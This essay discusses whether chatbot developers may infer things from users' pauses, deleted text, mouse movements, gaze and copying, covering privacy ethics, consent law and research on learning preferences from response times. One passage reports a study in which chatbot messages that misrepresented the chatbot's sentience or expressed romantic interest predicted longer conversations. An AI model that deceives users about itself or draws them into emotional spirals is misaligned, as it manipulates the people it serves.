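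Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite position. Under his Inference Principle, anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they want from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys don't work. Smith did not realise Tom could infer this and did not want him to know it. Mainz thinks Tom has clearly done nothing wrong. Tom learned about the dialysis from Smith and about kidneys from a textbook, and if every step was legitimate, it is hard to see how the inference could be illegitimate.

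Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson demand too much. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican. His neighbour Jones owns one and loves talking about it, but hides his politics. If Tim knows he won't be able to help inferring Jones's politics, their view seems to require him to cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck.

This is a good objection to applying the duty to people, who often can't control what occurs to them. Mainz applies his principle to computers too. He thinks that merely having a thought can't violate anyone's rights, but adds that readers who disagree can still accept the principle when a machine-learning model makes the inference, because the inference then doesn't happen in anyone's mind. Still, the objection is much weaker against applying the duty to companies. Tim can't easily avoid his conclusion, but a developer has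 to build a system that turns pauses into estimates, and can decide not to.

The two positions differ less about the deleted line than one might expect. A developer who recorded it secretly presumably did not obtain it legitimately. The Inference Principle then doesn't permit the inference, though it doesn't make it a further violation. Rumbold and Wilson would object to the inference as well, because her deleting the line gave the developer some reason to think she wanted to keep it private.

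They disagree more about what she sent. If the chatbot infers from her illness and a few dates she mentions that she is pregnant, Mainz would allow the inference because she provided the information herself. Rumbold and Wilson would count it as an infringement if the developer had reason to think she wanted to keep a pregnancy private. Her request to leave out the illness doesn't settle this. It suggests she doesn't want her manager to know about her health, but she may not mind the chatbot knowing.

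For Mainz, whether the developer may learn from her lingering depends on whether it obtained the timing data legitimately. In a footnote, Mainz suggests that Tom may have obtained the information illegitimately, by deception, if he asked Smith for it because he knew what it would reveal and knew that Smith didn't. A developer that records pauses is often in a similar position, since pauses are useful partly because they reveal things users haven't said. If the footnote is right, the principle permits much less data analysis than it first appears to.

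Mainz also separates making an inference from using it. He thinks Facebook can infer people's politics from their friends' politics without violating their privacy, but may act wrongly if it then uses the inference to manipulate voters. So even if the chatbot does nothing wrong by inferring that the woman wants a blunter letter, it might still be wrong to make the letter blunter without telling her.

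### What people can consent to

A developer could ask for permission to record pauses and unsent text. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that such permission would mean much, because people can't give informed consent to uses of their data that they can't foresee. For example, a voice actor may agree to let a model narrate audiobooks in his voice without anticipating that it could also produce hate speech.

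Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of Target, an American retailer whose algorithm identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. A father complained that the company was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, and later found out that she was pregnant. Customers may expect a shop to know what they buy, but few would expect it to work out that they are pregnant. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that rules about consent usually cover the data that companies collect about people but often neglect the data they generate about them.

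Informed consent may still be possible, because people often agree to a kind of activity without knowing every result. Someone who asks an accountant to check her books, for example, agrees to let him find whatever is wrong with them. The woman could similarly let the chatbot use her pauses to estimate which draft she prefers, without anticipating each estimate. That would not give the developer permission to estimate her mood or her health. If she had agreed only to let the developer store her chats so that she could read them again, she would not have agreed to any of these estimates. But the Inference Principle would allow all of them, because the developer would have obtained the chats legitimately. This is a serious weakness in the principle, since she would give up a great deal of privacy by agreeing to something that sounded harmless.

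The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 2018, treats consent in the narrower way. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that people must consent by a clear affirmative act, and that the consent must be specific, informed and given separately for each purpose. They can withdraw it at any time. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, so a company that can rely on another ground doesn't need it. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent also doesn't make a company's earlier use of the data unlawful. Mainz takes a similar view of the ethics. If someone withdraws her consent from Google, Google should make no further inferences about her, but it didn't violate her rights by making the earlier ones.

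People disagree more about how far the law should protect inferred data. Pistilli and Trevelin cite a proposal to expand the definition of health data to include what companies infer about people's health. Under that definition, an estimate that the woman is pregnant would count as health data even if she had never mentioned it. Mainz thinks privacy laws should probably not cover inferences from legitimately obtained information. The United States has separate privacy laws for different sectors instead of a general regulation like the GDPR. Its privacy law grew largely out of an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who held that the right to privacy ends when a person publishes the facts or consents to their publication.

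The GDPR also gives people a right to ask for the deletion of their data, but Pistilli and Trevelin point out that removing its influence from a trained model would require retraining the model, which takes a lot of time and money. Deleting the woman's chat would therefore remove the record but not the adjustments developers had already made because of it. One conversation probably changes a large model very little, so a stored copy of her words may concern her more. Still, because she can't undo the training afterwards, developers have a strong reason to ask her beforehand.

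In practice, much depends on companies' own policies, and the six that King and colleagues read often left out essential information. Marmor's test suggests what such policies should make clear. Someone who deletes a chat may reasonably assume the company won't train on it later. If she opens a chat labelled "temporary", she may assume the company won't train on it at all. If she presses thumbs-down, she may think she is sending only a rating. A company that also took the whole conversation, or treated the rating as permission to train on a chat she had excluded, would learn more from the click than she meant to tell it. Where such an assumption is wrong, the company should correct it next to the button, because few people read the policy.

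### The attentive friend

Most people want their friends to notice when they are upset, even if they don't say so, and good doctors notice symptoms that a patient hasn't mentioned. Suppose a user types that she wants to die, deletes it, and asks for help with a cover letter. A chatbot that could see the deleted sentence but only helped with the cover letter would be failing her badly.

Rumbold and Wilson describe a person who leaves a diary about her suicidal thoughts where a loved one can find it, partly by accident and partly in the hope that they will. They admit that it may be indeterminate whether she meant to disclose her thoughts, and therefore what others owe her. They also hold that other moral considerations can outweigh a right to privacy, and saving a life is an obvious candidate.

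But people know that a friend may see how they feel from their face, and patients expect doctors to look for symptoms. In Marmor's terms, nobody has changed what the situation reveals. People who phone the Samaritans helpline can also expect volunteers to pay attention to how they sound. But Radar looked for distress in people who had not called, and alerted followers they had not chosen to confide in. The comparison with a friend therefore supports a chatbot that responds to distress in the messages it receives, but not one that secretly reads unsent text. A developer who wanted to check unsent text for emergencies could tell users, though some would then type those sentences elsewhere.

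Friends are also tactful about what they notice. Véliz discusses an example from the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeroen van den Hoven, in which a woman runs into her former partner with his new lover and is visibly anxious. Cocking and van den Hoven think people can respect her privacy by not remarking on her anxiety. Véliz thinks this is kind but doesn't protect her privacy, which she lost once everyone noticed.

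Tact is harder for a chatbot that has read a deleted line. The anxious woman can probably guess that the others noticed, but a user may have no idea that the chatbot read the line if it just becomes gentler. If it asks about the line instead, as the view based on endorsement would recommend, it confronts the user with something she had decided not to say. A chatbot that never reads unsent text avoids this dilemma, but it will miss some people who need help.

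Helping someone in the moment is also different from training on what she held back. Rumbold and Wilson note that the duties attached to a right to privacy can differ in strength. The need to catch a murderer might justify a detective learning some facts about a suspect and telling certain colleagues, but not learning everything or telling the public. In the same way, danger to a user could justify showing her a helpline number without justifying the company keeping her sentence as training data. She benefits from the help immediately and can refuse it. Training mostly benefits the company and later users, and it doesn't depend on her being in danger. Similarly, in medicine, a patient who agrees to an operation has not agreed to take part in a study.

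One could object that a chatbot can recognise distress only because developers trained it on examples, just as doctors learn from earlier patients. And if a developer pools signals from thousands of users without identifying any of them, it is unclear whose privacy suffers, a question Rumbold and Wilson leave open. Developers can also use technical safeguards such as differential privacy, which Apple uses. Pistilli and Trevelin describe it as allowing statistical learning while protecting individuals' data. Such methods are a good answer to the fear that someone will read the woman's deleted line, but not to the complaint that the company used her drafts without telling her.

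Developers could instead ask volunteers to let them record pauses and unsent text for training. Volunteers may write their drafts differently when they know about the recording, which would make the data less useful. On this view, developers should accept that.

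## Whether hesitation shows how much people want something

The objections to recording pauses matter most if pauses reveal something. The best-developed argument that they do is based on response time, which is how long a person takes to choose. People tend to choose more slowly when they like the options about equally, and psychologists had found this pattern in colour preferences by 1937.

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, imagine offering Anne and Bob $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both take the $40, so their choices don't show who is more patient. But Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. Her faster decision suggests that she found the $40 more attractive than Bob did, so she is probably more patient.

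If the woman with the resignation letter takes a long time to pick the mild draft, she probably prefers it only slightly. Her response time is evidence of how strongly she prefers it, but her choice is still the evidence of which draft she prefers.

### How the drift-diffusion model works

Most of this research relies on the drift-diffusion model, which explains choices and response times together. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence for one option over the other. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, the difference in utility between the options (how much more the person likes one than the other), while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks the better option if the total reaches +a first, and the worse one if it reaches −a first. A larger a means the person is more cautious and needs more evidence to decide.

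If the noise has unit variance, the formulas are:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 for large ones. The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap of 2av. For a person with a = 1, the two formulas give these values (the units of time depend on the noise and aren't seconds):

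| Utility difference v | Picks the better option | Mean choice (better = +1, worse = −1) | Mean decision time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3 |

A developer who saw only choices would struggle to tell v = 2 from v = 3, because the person almost always picks the better option in both cases. But the person decides almost a third faster when v = 3.

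The last column follows from the formulas. The mean choice is tanh(av), and dividing it by the mean time gives v/a. For any one person, this ratio is proportional to the utility difference, so a ratio twice as large means a preference twice as strong.

Individual decision times vary a lot, so a single fast decision is weak evidence of a strong preference. Under the model, a researcher would need about 25 timed decisions at each preference strength before the gap between the two average times was twice its standard error. With choices alone, she would need more than 300.

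### What choices alone can't reveal

The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) investigates what an observer can learn without knowing the form of the noise.

Suppose the woman's feelings about the two drafts vary from day to day, and she would pick the mild one on 60% of days. She could still prefer the blunt one on average, if she only slightly prefers the mild one on those days and strongly prefers the blunt one on the other 40%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if this day-to-day noise can have any distribution that averages zero, we can't infer a preference from choice frequencies, even if she picks the mild draft 95% of the time.

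Such lopsided noise can arise naturally. In one of their examples, a person chooses between 1 for certain and a 1/20 chance of 20. His attitude to risk varies uniformly within a fixed range. He takes the certain payment 60% of the time, yet his average utility is slightly higher for the lottery, because when he does prefer the lottery, he prefers it strongly.

Response times help because a fast choice indicates a large difference in utility. Let p be the share of occasions on which the woman picks the mild draft, and let F(t) be the share of her choices of a given draft that she makes within time t. She prefers the mild draft on average if

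p × F_mild(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_blunt(t) for every time t

In other words, she must have picked the mild draft at least as often as the blunt one by every deadline we could set. Say she makes 100 decisions and picks the mild draft 60 times. If 20 of her choices within three seconds are for the mild draft and 8 are for the blunt one, and the mild draft also leads at every other deadline, we can conclude that she prefers it. If those two numbers are reversed, her strongest feelings seem to favour the blunt draft, and we can't conclude which one she prefers.

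The condition reveals no preference in the lottery example either. The person's fastest choices are all for the lottery, but most of his choices are for the certain payment. An observer who checked the response times would at least avoid the wrong conclusion.

The theorem needs no formula for how speed depends on utility, but it assumes the relationship is the same for both options. That assumption fails if the mild draft is longer and takes more time to read. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) works out what observers can still infer under weaker assumptions about speed, and what more they can infer under stronger ones. No version rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational woman. Response times depend only on the size of the utility difference, so she would choose the option she wants less exactly as quickly as a rational woman would choose the one she wants more.

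The theorem also concerns people who face the same choice many times, whereas a chatbot user normally sees a pair of answers once.

### Predicting new choices

If someone quickly picks an apple over crisps and slowly picks a banana over crisps, she probably prefers the apple to the banana. Her choices alone don't show this, because she prefers both to crisps. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues made this a precise rule for people whose choices vary, assuming the noise is symmetric. The rule compares one point from each distribution of response times, and the position of that point depends on how often the person made the choice. Comparing average times instead would be wrong.

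The published version of their paper tested the rule on snack choices. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) reports that the rule correctly predicted 81% of the choices that the researchers hadn't used to infer preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani applied the method to two existing datasets of choices between gambles, where it correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices. The standard methods they tried, which assume particular formulas for utility and noise, predicted at most 60% and 59% correctly.

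This is a large improvement, but some of it may come from dropping bad assumptions rather than from the timing data. To predict how often people would choose each gamble, the researchers assumed that the noise has the same shape for every pair, and the advantage over the standard methods disappeared.

### People who made the same choice

Konovalov and Krajbich tested the reasoning about Anne and Bob on real people. In one experiment, 61 people each made 30 decisions, the first of which was whether to accept a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. The researchers used all 30 decisions to estimate how much each person disliked losses. Among the 44 who refused the first coin flip, those who refused faster tended to dislike losses more, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (a perfect match would be 1). The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted, but that group was too small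 for it to be statistically significant.

They also ran a longer experiment on gambles and took data from two older ones, on delayed payments and on sharing money. From each experiment, they picked a few questions that most people had answered the same way. Ranking the people who gave the usual answer by response time produced correlations between 0.50 and 0.84.

Hesitation also predicted changes of mind. When people faced the same question about delayed payments twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.17 for those they repeated. For gambles the difference was larger, 2.36 seconds against 1.4.

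Researchers can even infer preferences without seeing any choices. If Anne slows down when the delayed payment rises from $40 to $50, the larger payment has made her decision harder, so she was probably leaning towards the $25. Konovalov and Krajbich estimated each person's preferences from the tenth of questions that took that person longest, and these estimates correlated at 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates based on choices. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2008) found that, for groups of people, response times alone gave nearly the same estimates of impatience as choices did.

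The time someone takes to decide can reveal a preference they want to keep private. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that in a town where nearly everyone supports one candidate, a long stop in the voting booth may signal dissent. In an experiment described in Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others*, participants worked out how somebody liked to share money from only the options and the time the person took to decide.

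### When hesitation contradicts the answer

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, adapted the method to surveys in which each person answers a question once. They treated a group's answers and response times as if they came from one person whose feelings vary. In a representative survey of people in the UK, they compared groups such as women and men on questions about inequality, gender discrimination and the environment. For almost 40% of the questions, the response times contradicted a significant result from the answers alone.

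The researchers suspect that some respondents gave the answer they thought was expected of them. For example, some women might oppose gender quotas but feel that they ought to support them, and so say yes slowly. Response times are supposed to reveal the opinion these people chose not to give. But a slow yes could equally come from someone who supports quotas after weighing a difficult question. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers chose not to adjust for other influences on speed, such as age, though they advise others to do so.

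Response times may be more useful for people who follow a default, whose choices reveal nothing under Goldin and Reck's method. Benkert and colleagues assume that two opposite defaults shift people equally far, and that someone who is truly indifferent follows either one equally fast. Anyone who follows a default faster than that really prefers the default option, whether it is joining a pension plan or staying out. The share who prefer joining and the share who prefer staying out must add up to 100%, so a researcher can look for the time limit at which they do. If 70% of employees join within ten seconds when joining is the default, and 30% of similar employees decline within ten seconds when staying out is the default, then 70% prefer to be in the plan.

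Benkert and colleagues tested this on data from an existing experiment that also included a neutral version of the choice. Their estimate was very close to what people chose in the neutral version, and closer than other methods' estimates. This is encouraging because the same approach could correct for users' tendency to pick whichever draft appears first.

### Training reward models on response times

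AI researchers mostly want response times so they can learn preferences from fewer comparisons. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips alone hardly distinguish one product from another. But if a customer hesitates before skipping a lamp, she probably dislikes it less than a product she skips at once.

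They studied a system that tries to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of her time. It shows her pairs of options, records her choices and response times, estimates her utilities with the ratio v/a, and drops the weakest options after each round. The method assumes that an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, so the system can combine evidence from different pairs.

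In their analysis, response times help most when preferences are strong. With choices alone, the weight of a comparison in the estimate depends on how much the person's choices vary. For a = 1, this weight falls from 0.071 at v = 2 to 0.010 at v = 3, because the person almost never picks the worse option. With response times, the weight depends on mean decision times, which fall only from 0.48 to 0.33 over the same range. When preferences are weak, response times add little but do not make the estimate worse. In simulations built on three datasets of real choices, the system identified the favourite option more reliably with response times than without them.

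A developer who trains a chatbot usually can't choose the pairs so carefully, and normally has only one judgement for each. Dividing that judgement by its response time doesn't work, because the formula relates averages. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) therefore first estimate the average time for each kind of pair. They also make a rough first guess at the rewards, and use it to correct for the distortion that errors in the estimated times would normally cause. As a result, errors of 10% in the estimated times and the first guess distort the final rewards by closer to 1%.

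For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, they prove that a model's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if it is trained only on choices, but much more slowly if it is also trained on response times. Their method also did better than training on choices alone in experiments with artificial and partly artificial data, including comparisons of images. But they assume that everyone shares the same reward function, apart from differences already recorded in the data.

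People also differ in how fast they decide, so Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compare each annotator's times only with her own. Suppose one annotator takes 4, 9 and 20 seconds over three comparisons, and another takes 15, 30 and 60. ResponseRank treats the 4-second and 15-second decisions as each annotator's strongest preference. It then trains the reward model to give the answer an annotator picked the higher reward, with larger gaps for the comparisons she decided faster. Because this uses only the order of the times, a decision interrupted by an hour-long break has the same effect as any other slowest decision. However, the method can't detect an annotator who is nearly indifferent about everything.

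With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a reward model trained only on choices while using 61% to 83% of the data. It performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, and the researchers concluded that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in that dataset. This is probably because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, which added to the recorded times. The method itself seems sound, because ranking the comparisons by how much four annotators agreed raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 3 percentage points.

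### What one model can't learn from choices

A reward model trained on one population may fail for people with different tastes. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained models to infer a new person's rewards from a few of her choices, without retraining. They prove that a simple model of this kind can still mispredict some people after seeing infinitely many of their choices.

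The model they analyse has a single layer. It multiplies each choice, scored +1 or −1, by the difference in features between the two options, and averages the results. Then it applies a fixed linear transformation to estimate the person's rewards. But the average depends on the tanh of the rewards, which flattens out when preferences are strong, and no single linear transformation can undo that flattening for everyone. Dividing average choices by average response times avoids this problem by removing the tanh, as in the table above.

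If the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, ordinary logistic regression, which Li and colleagues use as their baseline, can recover a person's rewards from enough varied choices. Sun and colleagues' theorem therefore concerns one way of processing choices rather than the information in them. It doesn't support their conclusion that adapting to new people from choices alone is impossible even for powerful models.

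Their experiments with this simple model and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, do suggest that response times help in practice. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly for people from the same population as the training data ("similar") and for people from outside it ("different").

| Data and model | People | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simple model | similar | 93.6 | 87.8 |
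| Simulated, simple model | different | 78.3 | 89.1 |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | similar | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | different | 69.4 | 87.5 |
| Real food choices, GPT-2 | similar | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| Real food choices, GPT-2 | different | 63.1 | 70.5 |

The real data came from 42 people in a laboratory who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. The figures are for 16 example choices per person. With only 4 examples, response times raised accuracy for different people from 58.1% to 60.5%. In the simulations, response times made predictions for similar people slightly worse.

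### Other reasons for being slow

The positive results with real response times mostly come from people making short, simple decisions while paying attention. Konovalov and Krajbich, whose subjects took 1 to 3 seconds on average, warn that their results may not extend to slower and more complex choices. Benkert and colleagues do cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, where studies found that journal editors take longer over papers of borderline quality and that the time eBay sellers take to answer an offer depends on how good it is. Still, choosing between two drafts of a letter requires reading them, which is very different from looking at two snacks.

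Reading time is the most obvious problem. The formulas cover only the time spent deciding, so researchers have to subtract the time spent reading the options. Li and colleagues treat reading time as a constant and found that not knowing it made little difference, but Sawarni and colleagues note that it may depend on the text. If the person with a = 1 takes 1 unit of time to read the pair with v = 2 and 1.5 units to read the pair with v = 3, and nobody subtracts that time, the ratios are 0.65 and 0.54, so her stronger preference looks like the weaker one. Response times are most useful for strong preferences, but people decide those fastest, so reading time can easily hide the differences between them.

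Caution has a similar effect. If two people both have v = 2, but one has a = 1 and the other has a = 2, the more cautious one takes about twice as long. Her ratio is 1 instead of 2, so she seems to care half as much. Comparing people only with themselves helps, unless they are more cautious about some decisions than others. The woman would probably take more care over a resignation letter than over a birthday message, so a system that ranked her decisions by speed would rate the resignation letter as less important to her.

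She might also be slow because she is torn. The drift rate depends only on the difference between the options, so the model predicts the same long pause whether she doesn't care about either draft or sees strong reasons for each. A chatbot should treat these cases differently. If she doesn't care, it can pick either draft, but if she is torn, it might suggest a third that is honest about the manager without being insulting.

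Some researchers instead interpret long response times as a sign of careful thought. Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge that researchers might disagree about whether a slow decision is well informed or close to a guess. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommended giving more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation, whereas ResponseRank gives them smaller reward gaps. Each approach may be right for some decisions, but response times don't show which ones.

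Fast choices can also mislead. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019), in *Fast then Slow*, found that the effect disappears when people have time and a reason to revise their choices. A quick choice may therefore reflect how the options were presented. An annotator who clicks the first answer without reading either one would also appear to have very strong preferences.

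People can change how long they take to decide once they know that it matters. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that customers might do this to hide how much they want a product. If a shop raised its prices for people who decided quickly, a customer who knew this would have a good reason to wait.

### Testing response times in ordinary use

A convincing test would use the choices people make while doing their own work. Researchers would have to record how long each answer was, whether the person had switched to another window, what device they were using, and how many comparisons they had already made, since people get faster with practice. Researchers could randomise the order of the answers and sometimes show two answers of equal length, which would help separate reading time from deciding time. A few questions with obvious answers would give a baseline speed for each person.

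They would also need an independent measure of how strongly people preferred what they chose. They could show some pairs again a week later to see whether people reverse slow choices more often than fast ones, as people did in the laboratory. They could also ask people to rate the strength of some preferences, on a separate screen after the response time has been recorded.

The most informative test would compare a reward model trained on the real response times with one trained on the same times shuffled among each person's choices, a control Kaufmann and colleagues used in their simulations. If both models predicted new choices equally well, the timing data would have added nothing. A developer should also compare the gain from response times with the gain from spending the same money on ordinary comparisons or second opinions, because annotators' agreement helped on MultiPref and their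 response times did not.

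## Whether silent reactions help train language models

Chang and colleagues estimate that only 1–3% of users rate answers. They took this figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a software vendor's guide from 2024, so the exact figure is doubtful. *DRIFT* also warns that people who rate answers often have extreme opinions. Developers have to infer everyone else's opinions from their behavior.

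Some users complain in their next message, expressing a judgement to the chatbot but not to its developer. Others only read, scroll, copy or leave, without expressing any judgement.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues built a dataset called IFLLM to test reactions that people didn't express. The participants were 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They picked Wikipedia topics, calibrated their webcams, and asked chatbots at least three questions about each topic. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and the webcam software's estimate of where the worker was looking. The data cover 1,336 questions. For 695 of them, the worker saw two chatbots' answers side by side and had to choose between them before asking anything else.

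The researchers turned each recording into features, such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far into it they read. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the worker's choice. It was right 64% of the time, while reward models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The text-only models probably did poorly because all the chatbots wrote decent answers on topics the workers didn't know well. Workers tended to choose the answer they had spent longer on and read further. In research on response times, by contrast, a long delay before choosing suggests a weak preference.

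Accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse features and to 63% without the gaze features, so the mouse data mattered more. Long answers overflowed their text box, and workers had to move the mouse there to scroll, so its movements closely followed their reading. They could read short answers with the mouse anywhere, and for those the model relied much more on gaze. The mouse data were therefore useful partly because they recorded scrolling, and people reading on a phone would leave different traces.

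The 64% accuracy figure is probably too high. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features by training a forest on all the data, including the comparisons later used for testing, so features that matched the test choices by luck were more likely to be picked. Accuracy with all the features was 61%, and selecting features without the test data would probably have given a result between 61% and 64%. With 695 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the evidence that mouse and gaze data helped at all is moderate.

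Most chatbot users also see one answer at a time. When the workers saw single answers, a forest trained on the recordings explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings on a five-point scale. It did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one. Its accuracy was 63%, compared with 52% for a text-only model, but that test had only 248 comparisons.

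Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, suggest that researchers can extract more useful information from gaze data by treating attention as spread around the point where a reader is looking. Their reward model used this approach and predicted preferences more accurately than a baseline.

Weak signals can still be useful in large numbers. For a close comparison, a guess that is right with probability q provides about (2q − 1)² as much information as a reliable rating. At 61% accuracy, that is 0.22², or about 0.05. Suppose 2 users in 100 rate an answer and a developer guesses what the other 98 thought. Those guesses provide as much information as about 5 ratings, more than tripling the developer's total. But this holds only if the errors are random. If people also linger over confusing answers, the guesses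 will be wrong in the same direction, and collecting more of them won't help.

### From predicting choices to training models

Chang and colleagues next trained eight small language models on the predicted choices. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the other. GPT-4.1 mini, a larger language model, then scored the models' answers to 300 new questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows how much the average score rose. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05. All the predictions also used basic facts about the text, such as its length.

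| Source of the preferences | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from the text alone | 0.12 |
| Predictions with gaze | 0.11 |
| Predictions with mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Predictions with mouse | 0.35 |

The rise from 0.12 to 0.35 is the paper's main result for training. As with prediction, mouse data helped most with long answers, where the gain was 0.43, compared with 0.22 for short ones.

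Training on the forest's guesses from mouse movements worked better than training on the workers' actual choices, which is surprising because the forest had learned to make its guesses from those same choices. This is probably because the forest's guesses came with confidence levels, and the researchers used a training method that gives confident guesses more weight. The workers' choices had no confidence levels, so the researchers used a simpler method for them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that watching people is better than asking them.

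The forest that used both mouse and gaze data predicted choices best, but oddly it produced only about half the gain of the forest that used mouse data alone. The researchers suspect that it had fitted noise in the gaze data. People who rated one model's answers to 30 questions agreed that training on mouse and gaze data had improved them, but they didn't rate the mouse-only version, which had scored highest.

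The setting limits what developers can conclude about ordinary use. The workers were paid, had agreed to be recorded, and knew they would have to judge every answer, so they had a reason to read both. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg stops reading at the number. Developers would take her mouse movements as a sign that she disliked the answer, although it told her what she wanted to know.

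### What it means when nobody copies an answer

Other silent signals are easier to collect, because an app can simply log when someone copies an answer. But an answer that nobody copies is hard to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two things that are each either 0 or 1:

copied = liked × inclined to copy

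A user who copies an answer must have liked it and had a use for the copy. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no use for a copy. The likelihood of the second case depends on the task. The paper's example is that people copy good factual answers into their notes but rarely copy conversation, however much they enjoy it. This example is not a measurement, but people surely copy some kinds of answer more than others.

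Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's factual answers and 80% of its conversational ones. They copy 60% of the factual answers they like, 5% of the conversational answers they like, and none of the answers they dislike. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as disliked will conclude that users like 48% of the factual answers and 4% of the conversational ones. A chatbot trained on those labels would learn to make its conversational answers read more like factual ones.

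The correction works out how likely it is that a user liked an answer she didn't copy. If p is the probability that she likes the answer and t the probability that she is inclined to copy it, then

P(liked, given not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

In the example, users liked 62% of the factual answers they didn't copy and 79% of the conversational ones. The method trains one model to estimate p and another to estimate t. It then counts an uncopied conversational answer as 79% liked and 21% disliked, updates both models, and repeats.

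The researchers tested this correction on three datasets of rated answers by simulating which of the liked answers people would copy and hiding the other ratings. With the correction, the reward model explained more of the variation in the true ratings than it did when every uncopied answer was counted as disliked. The share explained rose from 12% to 31% in one dataset, from 15% to 52% in another, and from 55% to 79% in the third. The correction helped most when people copied few of the answers they liked.

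The simulation assumed that a copy always means approval, but a programmer may copy faulty code to show a colleague what went wrong. A more basic problem is that the copy rate depends only on the share of answers users like multiplied by the share of liked answers they copy. If users copy 30% of answers, they may like 30% and copy all of those, or like every answer and copy 30%. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof relied on the same kind of ambiguity. The paper proves that its correction is unbiased, but only if the estimated probabilities are right. A developer could estimate them more accurately by asking a sample of users in each task whether they liked the answer.

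Leaving is just as ambiguous, because people leave when they are dissatisfied but also when they have what they came for. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding failures in AI agents, lists an abrupt end to a session among its high-confidence signs of dissatisfaction, alongside a thumbs-down. By contrast, *SkillChain* (2026) counted it as a success for its shopping assistant when users scrolled to the end, spent longer on the page, or came back.

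A user staying in a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot's answers were good. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience also predicted longer conversations.

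Still, behaviour can show effects that ratings don't. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), long waits for an answer made people less likely to keep asking questions, but this effect did not show up in their votes on the answers. This is a good reason to make a chatbot faster, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of two answers is better.

### The dispute over follow-up messages

Unlike a silent reaction, a follow-up message contains words. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption that lets developers learn from these messages: when users correct a chatbot, its next answer satisfies them more on average than the last one did. The paper notes that this can fail when the chatbot misunderstands, the user is moving on to the next part of the task, or her goals have changed. When the woman with the resignation letter asked the chatbot to leave out her illness, the draft she was correcting had done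 exactly what she had asked a minute earlier.

Liu and colleagues tested whether such messages improve training. For each condition, they took 20,000 conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, a collection of everyday chats. They had GPT-4o mini write better answers to questions that had led to complaints. They gave it only the original question in one version, and added the old answer and the user's complaint in the other. They then trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers.

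The table compares results on two sets of test questions: MT-Bench, which is short and simple, and WildBench, which is longer and harder. Higher scores are better.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaints | MT-Bench, with complaints | WildBench, without complaints | WildBench, with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
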